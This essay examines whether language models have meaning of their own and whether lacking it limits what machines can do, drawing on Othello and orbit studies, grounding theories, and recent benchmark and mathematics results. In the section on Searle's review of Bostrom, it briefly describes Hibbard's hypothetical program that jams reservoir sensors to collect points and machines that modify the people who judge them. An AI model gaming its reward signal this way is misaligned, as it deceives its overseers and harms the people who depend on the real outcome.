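Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to test whether learning to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would lead it to Newton's law of gravitation. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). The team then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. A network that already used something like Newton's law should have needed few examples, but the forces this one predicted were badly wrong.

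The team repeated the test with thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Each of the five samples of systems produced a different formula. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. As a control, the team gave a very simple predictor the true masses, relative positions and velocities, and the same search then recovered Newton's law every time. So the examples contained enough information, but the network didn't generalise from them correctly.

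Vafa and colleagues look at what a network does when it has to learn something new from a few examples. This method avoids one problem with probes. Many facts may be readable from a network's vectors, and a probe can't determine which of them the network relies on.

Vafa and colleagues also tried this on Othello. They gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 labelled games, and checked whether different sequences of moves that lead to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 whether or not it had first trained on Othello moves. Networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network trained to draw the board often got discs wrong but still got the legal moves right. Vafa and colleagues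 conclude that such networks recover "enough of" the board to work out the next move. They also cite a 2024 analysis by the pseudonymous jylin04 and colleagues, who found that an Othello network's calculations were more like a collection of rules of thumb than a single coherent model.

These results qualify those of Li and colleagues but don't overturn them. Li's team judged its edits by their effect on legal moves, which is the information that Vafa's team thinks such networks keep. Training on moves also taught the transformer something more general. When Vafa and colleagues then trained it to tell which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer that had not trained on moves first.

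The team also tested three general-purpose models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The team didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, even though the models' training text included plenty of physics. The test covered only five solar systems per model, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so it mainly illustrates that knowing a law is different from recognising when to apply it.

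Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first attributed the orbit network's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any other two. Liu and colleagues probed the trained network for the coordinates and got an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, so it still represented positions imprecisely. Newton's law requires the distance to the sun, which a network can't calculate reliably from imprecise positions.

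They therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise so that small errors wouldn't build up. The networks predicted orbits well, but they still didn't use Newton's law. The remaining cause was how much of the orbit they could look back at. If the time between observations, $\Delta t$, is short, Newton's law gives a planet's next position from only the last two:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t\rVert^{3}}\,\Delta t^2$$

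For example, take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where $GM = 1$, and let $\Delta t = 0.2$. If its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), the formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. The formula doesn't need earlier positions, but a network that has a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

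When Liu and colleagues limited a network to the last two positions, a linear probe could recover the force from its vectors with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, but the shape of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With a hundred positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. The networks given more positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

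Liu and colleagues used probes here, which could only detect quantities the researchers already knew to look for, so the evidence that the networks *use* forces or ellipses is weaker than in the Othello research. Still, their explanation is convincing. Training rewarded good predictions, and ellipses gave the best ones.

It may be fair to call a network that fits ellipses a curve-fitter and not a physicist, but that describes its scientific ability and has little to do with meaning. Kepler didn't know the law of gravity either, and nobody thinks his statements about Mars were meaningless.

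### Words for smells and movements

People learn many words partly through their bodies. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using two large collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. According to *Words that make SENSE* (2026), the senses include interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's body, and the body parts range from the mouth to the feet.

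The models' ratings were most similar to people's on qualities that don't involve the senses or movement. They were less similar on the senses, and very little alike on movement. Models that were also trained on images gave visual ratings closer to people's.

Harnad or Bender and Koller might have expected this pattern, though in a more extreme form. However, the questions are odd ones to ask a language model. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which describes a similar comparison, notes that people have to draw on their senses and bodily experience to answer them. A model has never smelled a lemon, so it can only estimate what people would say. It probably does worst on movement because people seldom write down what every reader already knows from experience, such as how the legs move when someone climbs a ladder.

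*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* starts from the "embodied simulation" hypothesis in psychology, which holds that people understand a description partly by reactivating the sensations and movements that go with it. This hypothesis would make the gap more serious, because if understanding "kick" always requires such reactivation, a model trained only on text doesn't understand the word. But people understand many descriptions of things they have never felt or done, and someone blind from birth can know a great deal about colours.

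Text contains a surprising amount about colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave language models the codes that computers use for a few colours, such as [255, 0, 0] for red, and asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3, the largest model they tried, did well. Patel and Pavlick also showed models small grids made of text characters, with a few examples of words such as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could apply related words to new grids, even when they rotated the directions.

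The effect of training on images fits with this. Models that differ in their use of images can differ in other ways too, but agreement improves on the visual ratings in particular, as one would expect if the images were responsible. Images seem to add detail where text has little, but it is less clear that they add a kind of connection to the world that text lacks.

### Could a model's states be about coconuts?

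A table of the distances between cities fits a map of the country, its mirror image, and any other set of points with the same distances equally well. Similarly, the pattern of colour words in a network can match the pattern of colours without determining what the words are about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point against the idea that words could get their meaning entirely from their relations to other words. Many networks of words would be equally coherent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world. They call this the vector grounding problem, because it is Harnad's problem with vectors instead of symbols.

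They think much of the confusion about it arises because researchers use "grounding" for five different things:

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word to representations of sights, sounds or movements.
- **Relational grounding** connects a word to other words.
- **Communicative grounding** is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
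- **Epistemic grounding** connects a word to a store of facts, such as a database.

In their view, only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds, including Harnad's own solution, connect one representation to another. Linking the word "horse" to an image of a horse helps only if the image is already about horses.

Coelho Mollo and Millière support this with their own thought experiment, in which implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network trains on the recordings by predicting what comes next. The network's "words" would have rich connections to sights and movements. But like a language model, it would only receive data that people had produced through *their* dealings with the world. The recordings contain far more information about coconuts than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this a difference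 of degree. They conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding.

Their positive account takes two elements from Dretske and Millikan: a causal link to the thing represented, and a function acquired through selection or learning. Text can supply the causal link. For example, people saw coconuts and wrote about them, and training on those sentences shaped the network.

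Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the function especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Suppose some pattern in a model's vectors carries the information that coconuts float. The model gives correct answers because of it, the reviewers prefer those answers, and training strengthens the pattern's influence. The pattern is now there partly because it matches the facts about coconuts. If it later leads the model to write that a coconut will sink, it has failed at its function, much as the signal in Dretske's rat fails when the click comes without food.

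They don't claim that language models understand anything, and they think grounded states are unlikely to be enough for understanding.

One weakness is that reviewers reward answers they like, which aren't always true. If they prefer confident answers to correct ones, a pattern may acquire the function of producing answers that sound right to them, and it would then be about the reviewers' tastes as much as about coconuts. As with the frog, this makes the content of a model's states uncertain, but it doesn't show that they have none.

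Li and colleagues trained one Othello network on championship games between people and another on games generated by a program. Both networks contain patterns that match the board. On the causal account, the first network's patterns could be about games that people played, while the second's could be about nothing more than positions in the program's calculations. Probing or editing the networks could not reveal this difference, because it lies in where the game transcripts came from.

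Other people think that the structure researchers find in a network has meaning only for the researchers. Cárdenas-García counts the output of instruments that record from a patient's brain as syntactic, and a probe is like those instruments, so he is committed to this view. Othello is a good example for his side, because "D5 is black" is the researchers' description. The rules treat both colours alike, so the network would work the same way if its training games had come from people who played with coins and called the sides heads and tails.

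That is true of the label, but Ma and Kanai's distinction between labels and causal organisation applies here too. When Li and colleagues changed the vectors, the network's predicted moves changed, regardless of what anyone called the discs. So the network has its own structure, which matches the board's, but it remains unclear whether this structure is *about* anything.

Müller raises a different difficulty, that a system can use a symbol rightly or wrongly only if it has goals. An Othello network gains nothing from a legal move. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that training sets a standard of success even if the network doesn't care about it. Müller's examples also count against the view that being alive is enough for semantics, since he thinks that plants and protozoa have goals but no semantics.

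The experiments bear on these views very unequally.

| Finding | If models learn only surface statistics | If meaning comes from causes and function | If meaning exists only for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the board changes the predicted moves to match | Not expected | Expected | No prediction |
| Othello networks treat boards alike if the same moves are legal | Expected | Expected, since training rewards only legal moves | No prediction |
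| Orbit networks fit ellipses when they can look far back | Not expected | Expected, since ellipses predict best | No prediction |
| Ratings of senses and movement lag, and images help with vision | Expected | Expected, where text carries little information | No prediction |

The idea that models learn only surface statistics held up poorly when its most distinctive prediction was tested. It could still be true of parts of a network, and the inconsistent force laws that Vafa and colleagues found look very much like an example of this.

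The account based on causes and function fits all four findings, but partly because it is flexible. It predicts that models will learn whatever helps during training, and researchers often discover what helped only after the experiment. Someone could also accept that training selects useful patterns but deny that this gives the patterns meaning.

These experiments can't refute the view that meaning exists only for the researcher, because that view doesn't predict how any of them will turn out. For the same reason, its supporters can't reject an accurate model of an Othello board as evidence of meaning and then cite the lack of a law of gravity as evidence that meaning is absent.

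*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) challenges Coelho Mollo and Millière by asking whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. Their account seems to imply that they could. If a computer's memory were filled by coincidence with exactly the numbers that make up a trained model, the copy's states, like Swampman's, would be about nothing, at least at first, but it would give the same instructions for building a catapult as the original.

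## Whether a lack of meaning limits what machines can do

Neither Searle's Chinese Room nor the accidental copy of a trained model gives us a reason to expect a machine without meanings of its own to fail at any task. Anyone who defines AGI by performance and still thinks it requires meaning has to name tasks such a machine would fail at and explain why.

### Superintelligence without motives

In October 2014 Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy us, in *The New York Review of Books*. Searle thought this fear was unrealistic because such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). He accepted that nobody needs to care whether a computer that flies a plane is conscious. But he thought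 a malicious superintelligence could threaten us only if its malice was real, and that real malice requires consciousness.

He thought computers could be dangerous. In a passage that The Hedgehog Review (2014) quotes, he could easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human being they recognise. He dismissed only the idea that computers would set out to do this because of their own beliefs and desires.

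Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, replied that Searle was wrong, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. His examples don't involve malice. A machine might delude itself about what it observes, or modify the people whose approval it is supposed to earn. Suppose a program manages a city's reservoirs and gets points whenever the sensors read "full". If it finds a way to jam the sensors at that reading, it could keep earning points while the reservoirs run dry. Searle could say that the program never wanted this, and he might be right, but the city would still have no water. Searle's argument works against fears of malicious computers, but Bostrom was mainly worried about machines that pursue badly chosen goals.

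In *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems can't think or know anything. He wrote that ordinary devices "outperform us in ever more tasks, despite being no cleverer than a toaster". They can do this without semantic skills because people have filled the world with data and devices that suit them. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, from spring 2015, he compared such machines to a dishwasher, which is better than a person at washing dishes but not at thinking. He called people like Searle "AItheists", who reason that because computers are only syntactic engines, there is nothing to worry about.

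Floridi drew a good distinction between doing tasks better and thinking better, but he didn't apply it consistently. He called worries about superintelligence laughable, on the grounds that nobody knew how to build true AI. That is a reason to doubt that anyone will soon build a machine that *thinks* better than people, but not that a machine could outperform them at every intellectual task, just as a dishwasher outperforms them at washing dishes.

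Ned O'Gorman, writing in The Hedgehog Review, objected to Searle's distinction between simulating something and duplicating it. For Searle, an artificial heart is a duplicate because it pumps blood, which a computer model of a heart doesn't do. O'Gorman asked whether the artificial heart can skip a beat in a moment of terror. It duplicates only part of what a heart does, but people still call it an artificial heart because pumping is the part they need. Similarly, if we define AGI by performance, we need a machine only to do the tasks.

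However, if Floridi is right that machines succeed because people have arranged the world to suit them, they should do badly in settings that nobody has adapted for them.

### The robot and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) develop a more detailed version of this idea in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. An "affordance", in their terms, is an opportunity or obstacle that something presents to an agent with goals, such as a step that can be climbed or a locked door that keeps someone out. They argue that general intelligence depends on finding new affordances, and that organisms can do this because they build and maintain themselves. This gives them needs, so some things matter to them.

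Their main example is an engine block, which people make to drive a car. It could also be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles (which fit in the cylinders), or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an engine block in advance, because they depend on goals and circumstances that keep changing.
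2. One use doesn't follow deductively from another. The fact that the block can hold down paper doesn't imply that it can break a coconut.
3. An algorithm has only the objects, properties and relations in its initial description of the world, together with whatever follows deductively from them.
4. So an algorithm can't discover a use that wasn't already implicit in that description.

They then imagine a robot whose goal is to open coconuts. It can't break them by throwing them at a wall, and its only tool is an engine block that it uses as a paperweight. If it moves around at random, it may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it may also find that the block moves to the left when pushed, and it can't know which discovery will help. If the solution takes several steps, the robot can't tell that it is getting closer, so it can succeed only by luck.

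Suppose the robot can make 50 different movements and has to find the right sequence of three. There are $50^3 = 125{,}000$ possible sequences, and trying them all at a minute each would take nearly three months. If the robot could recognise progress after each movement, it would need at most 150 attempts, or two and a half hours. So the argument depends on whether a program can recognise progress that it can't deduce.

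The argument goes wrong at step 3. A program's conclusions need not follow deductively from its data, even though each of its steps follows from its rules. A weather program always produces the same forecast from the same measurements, but the measurements don't logically imply that the forecast is correct. Similarly, a robot that has seen bricks break tiles and stones break ice could guess that a hard corner will break a coconut. The guess might be wrong, but the robot can test it. Roli and colleagues accept that the robot could find the solution if it already had a rule that hard, sharp corners break breakable things. They assume that somebody would have to program this rule, but a robot could learn it without anyone having thought about coconuts.

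Step 1 is true, but it isn't a problem for programs. Nobody can list every English sentence in advance either, yet a program with a vocabulary of a few thousand words can write new ones. Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to a set of LEGO bricks, which fit together only in certain ways. If someone adds sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can specify the possible constructions in advance. But this limits programs that represent bricks only as things that click together. A program that represents them as pieces of plastic with a shape and a strength can work out what happens when someone cuts one in half.

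In the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, one person asks why an AI that learns would need a predefined list of uses. Another disputes the paper's claim that nothing an AI does comes from the history of its internal organisation, pointing out that language models have gigabytes of weights that they learned in training. Roli and colleagues had anticipated the first objection, replying that a learning program can't choose its own task because designers still choose the data and the standard of success. This is true of most programs, but it doesn't explain the failure in their example, because the robot has a goal from the start.

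They also consider that experiments might be unable to distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency, which might make their argument irrelevant in practice. They answer that their account of organisms explains more than an algorithmic one. That may be true, but it doesn't identify anything a machine can't do. Yet they also conclude that no algorithm could perform some of the behaviours of organisms. Strictly speaking, this can't be true of what an animal does in one lifetime, because an enormous table listing every situation the animal meets and how it responds would be an algorithm that produces the same behaviour.

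Nobody could write such a table, so there might still be a practical limit. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar distinction in response to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argued that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and mind. He thinks they showed at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. Practical limits can change, so we need evidence from actual machines.

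### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, offers a version that is easier to test. He borrows a distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point, target and set of possible moves. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and most problems are unclear until someone decides what matters. For example, someone whose friend says she is fine but has stopped answering her phone has no fixed set of responses to choose from.

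Jaeger argues that algorithms exist only in small worlds because no algorithm can decide what is relevant. To search for the relevant features of a situation, a program would need a set of candidates. But choosing the candidates already requires deciding what is relevant, which would take another search, and so on without end. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) holds that every organism can turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones, and that this ability is not computational.

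But something must stop this regress in organisms. Jaeger's example is a bacterium that distinguishes nutrients from toxins. Evolution has given it mechanisms that respond to the right chemicals, so it doesn't have to search through everything in the water to find out which ones matter. Training could do the same for a program. A self-driving car's network can learn to respond to pedestrians and ignore billboards without first considering every possible feature of the street. Jaeger might say that nothing is at stake for the network, which could be a reason to deny that pedestrians *matter* to it, but the network can still detect them.

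*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) challenges him more directly, with a mathematical model meant to formalise this ability to find what is relevant. If the model is right, machines could in principle have the ability, although a formal model is still a long way from a working machine.

Jaeger accepts that algorithms outperform people at many well-defined tasks, including chess, scheduling and long, intricate proofs. But his argument leads him to expect that they won't compete with people at tasks that require common sense, choosing goals, coping with ambiguity or looking at a problem in a new way. He calls AGI itself "extremely unlikely" within the current approach to AI in one place and "not possible" in another.

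### New uses for a brick

Psychologists already had a test similar to the engine-block problem. In the Alternative Uses Task, people think of as many unusual uses as they can for a common object, such as a brick. According to *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), language models sometimes match or exceed the average person's score. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes the comparisons between people and models as contradictory, probably because researchers used different methods. Models do produce unusual uses, but people have written a lot about bricks, so many of these uses may have appeared in a model's training text.

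*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared how varied the ideas were when 240 people and 66 language models listed uses for a brick. The team used software to turn the ideas into vectors, so that similar ideas were close together. Many responses formed clusters, such as building things or weighing things down. The team then scored each response by how far it was from the clusters or how clearly it fell between them. Grinding a brick up to make dye would score highly, as would stacking bricks for a game of "extreme Jenga".

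People's lists scored about 1.5 standardised units higher than the models' lists. Among the human lists, those furthest from anything the models produced got slightly higher originality ratings from human judges, so the gap wasn't just because people had more bad ideas. Similarly, the college admissions essays least like a model's tended to get higher ratings for creativity.

These results fit the idea that machines miss things people notice, but Moon and colleagues suggest explanations that have nothing to do with meaning. Training to predict text favours common ideas, further training on people's preferences narrows the range, and the usual settings for generating text filter out unlikely words. Developers could change all three. The study also compares many different people with many models that learned from much the same text, and one person answering 66 times would probably get repetitive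 too.

In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could solve a particular problem by finding a use for an object. For example, someone without a knife can open a sealed box with a key, because the key has a rigid, sharp tip. The team built a database of more than 4,000 objects and 150,000 possible uses, each linked to a part of the object and its physical properties. They then generated 14,000 tasks from the database and tested ten models on them.

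The models often chose a plausible object but got the part or the mechanism wrong. Performance fell by more than 60 percent when they also had to get these details right. Increasing model size soon brought little further improvement, and models from the GPT-5 family, which are good at logical reasoning, discovered fewer new tools than the much smaller Qwen3-32B. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a related weakness in which models may suggest a creative use without checking that the object has the properties required for that use.

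This is a bit like a robot that picks the engine block and then overlooks its corners, so it is some of the best evidence for Roli and colleagues' view. But Qian and colleagues used a language model to help write the database, so a machine helped to list the uses that other machines failed to find. And if Roli and colleagues are right that nobody can list all the uses of an object, the database must be incomplete, and a model might lose marks for a good answer that isn't in it. The results show that the models of the time were unreliable at this kind of problem, especially with rare uses, but not that algorithms can't solve it.

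### A theorem about what syntactic systems can't originate

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, the independent researcher Fabio Buono (2026) claims to have proved that there is a limit in principle on what machines can do. He defines a finite syntactic system as a finite set of symbols and starting expressions, with a finite set of rules for rewriting them. He argues that if such a system is consistent and can express enough arithmetic, there is at least one theorem about its own limits that it can't originate, though it could understand the theorem if someone else supplied it.

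His example has two rules for addition, where $s(x)$ means the number after $x$:

$$0 + x \to x \qquad\qquad s(x) + y \to s(x + y)$$

These are enough to work out that 2 + 1 is 3:

$$s(s(0)) + s(0) \;\to\; s(s(0) + s(0)) \;\to\; s(s(0 + s(0))) \;\to\; s(s(s(0)))$$

Now suppose we add two new symbols, $a$ and $b$, that stand for unspecified numbers. Neither rule applies to $a + b$, because $a$ is neither 0 nor something of the form $s(x)$. The system can therefore never turn $a + b$ into $b + a$, even though the order makes no difference when we add numbers.

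So far this is correct. Buono then argues that a system can't derive that it has frozen expressions, because its rules rewrite expressions and don't inspect the rules themselves. To derive this, it would have to go through its rules, note which symbol each one applies to, and find an expression that none of them covers.

But a short program could do that, and so could the systems in his theorem. He requires them to be able to encode their own expressions and rules as numbers, a technique that the logician Kurt Gödel introduced. Checking a finite list of rules against an expression then becomes ordinary arithmetic, and a system with enough arithmetic can prove the result, so it can derive the sentence that is supposed to be out of reach.

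The proof also has a similar problem where Buono argues that a finite system can't contain a representation of itself, because this would require an infinite series of levels. Writing a program that prints its own code is a standard programming exercise, and the encoding he relies on already lets a system represent itself.

Gödel's 1931 theorem states that in any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, some true statements about numbers have no proof. Such a system can still prove something about its own limits, namely that if it is consistent, it can't prove a certain sentence.

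Even if Buono's theorem were correct, it would not by itself be an argument against AGI, because such an argument requires a difference between people and machines. Buono accepts that the theorem would also apply to human reasoning if human reasoning is a finite syntactic system. He adds that a language model alone probably isn't expressive enough for the theorem to apply directly, so he considers a model together with a program that checks its proofs. But a mathematician who uses the same program has the same limit, because the program accepts only what its rules allow. To use the theorem against AGI, someone would first have to show that human reasoning is not a finite syntactic system, and the theorem doesn't show that.

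### Games without instructions

Jaeger's prediction can be tested with problems that nobody has explained to the machine. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. The player has to work out what the available actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all the environments, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent. Those results seemed to strongly support Jaeger's prediction at the time.

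They didn't stay that way for long. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* from the same month.

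Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points, so a low score can reflect how people connected a model to a test as well as what the model can do. Floridi might say that the adapted setup is another case of people arranging the world to suit a machine. That is fair, but it doesn't explain the 79 percent on the standard setup.

At the start of each game, the player doesn't know which actions are possible or what counts as winning, and has to work out what is relevant. Jaeger could reply that each game is still a small world, because a designer decided these things in advance. But if a world is small whenever somebody else knows the rules, then every test with an answer key is a small world. In that case, the low scores in March wouldn't have been evidence for Jaeger's view, and no scored test could count against it.

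### Proofs that nobody had found

Roli and colleagues also quote Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch. They argue that such an insight "is not algorithmic" and call it an act of "semantic meaning-making". If so, machines that only follow algorithms shouldn't be able to solve problems that require new insights. Jaeger's later concession about long proofs is already in tension with this conclusion.

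In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 and that mathematicians had worked on since. It concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. For instance, the corners and centre of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 are seven points that form 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that with very many points, the number of pairs can grow only barely faster than the number of points, however the points are arranged. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026).

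There were other successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had produced over the previous decade. These figures don't support the suspicion that machines are mostly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through more cases than a person could.

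Mathematics may still seem to offer little evidence about meaning. A proof checker such as Lean tests each line of a proof against fixed rules, much as someone could check the derivation of T from K without knowing what the letters stood for. Lean would accept a valid proof even if it had been typed at random. So a computer-checked proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that whatever produced the proof understood it.

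To *find* a proof, a machine needs some way to tell which ideas are promising, because it can't try every possible string of symbols. A fairly short formal proof might have 1,000 characters, written with an alphabet of 50, and there are $50^{1000}$, or about $10^{1699}$, strings of that length. Mathematicians say they rely on their grasp of what the concepts mean. A model relies on what it learned in training, which might include an internal model of the mathematics, like the Othello network's model of the board, or might be a large collection of tricks.

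The results don't show which of these is right, but anyone who is sure that the machines have no meanings of their own now has to accept that original research in mathematics doesn't require such meanings. Roli and colleagues could avoid this conclusion by saying that the models have insights after all, but then they would have to give up the claim that algorithms can't have them.

They could also point out that Erdős posed the question, not the model. This is a reasonable limit on what the disproof shows, because mathematics also involves choosing problems that will turn out to be worth 80 years of attention, which is much less well defined than solving them.

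### Puzzles with too many moves

Cárdenas-García and Miller cite evidence for the other side from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple. The study tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

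The models did well on fairly easy versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As they approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Telling them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. One model could complete a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11.

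Alex Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with help from the model Claude Opus. He pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three have no solution, so the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. He also argued that some Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write out in full. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one.

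The reply did not account for all the failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that answer length was no longer an obstacle. The models still began to struggle at around eight discs. But when the team used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

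Part of the collapse is what we would expect from a small error rate. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.999. With ten discs it needs 1,023 moves, and the chance of getting them all right is

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$$

The 15-disc puzzle needs 32,767 moves, and the chance of completing it is practically zero. If three copies of the model vote on every move and make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and the chance of completing the ten-disc puzzle rises to 99.7 percent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate voting scheme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They told a model the strategy, had it work out one move at a time, and completed the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

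In any case, the study is weak evidence for Cárdenas-García's view. The Tower of Hanoi is a purely formal task, and a program of a few lines can solve it with no understanding of what a disc is. Since formal rules are enough to solve the puzzle, a model can't be failing at it because it has only formal rules. People who understand the puzzle perfectly well would also make mistakes in a thousand moves.

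### Work that nobody can check automatically

A more serious difficulty for machines is work that has no answer key. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Still, a machine that could prove theorems but not give sensible advice about a failing school would fall short of AGI on most performance definitions.

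Jaeger would expect a gap like this, because open-ended tasks resemble his large worlds. A simpler explanation is that models are worse at open-ended tasks because they get less useful feedback on them. Developers train models partly by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Lean can check thousands of proofs a day, while a plan to improve a school might take years to evaluate, and people would still disagree about whether it had worked.

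ARC-AGI-3 helps to separate the two explanations, because the player doesn't know what the task is but the score is exact. Models improved quickly once developers could measure their progress, as expected if the obstacle is a lack of reliable feedback. They should have stayed near zero if the obstacle were unclear problems. The result favours the feedback explanation, though this is only one benchmark and its games are far simpler than a school.

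Some mathematicians think that solving problems is the wrong thing to measure, even where solutions are easy to check. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

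The medallists were making a different point from Searle's. They were concerned about what mathematics is for, because a proof can settle a question without helping people see why the answer is true. This could happen whether or not the machine that found the proof understood it, since even a mathematician who understands a proof can explain it badly. Explaining a proof so that other people can use its ideas is also a task, and machines may turn out to be good or bad at it, but Lean can't test how well they do it.
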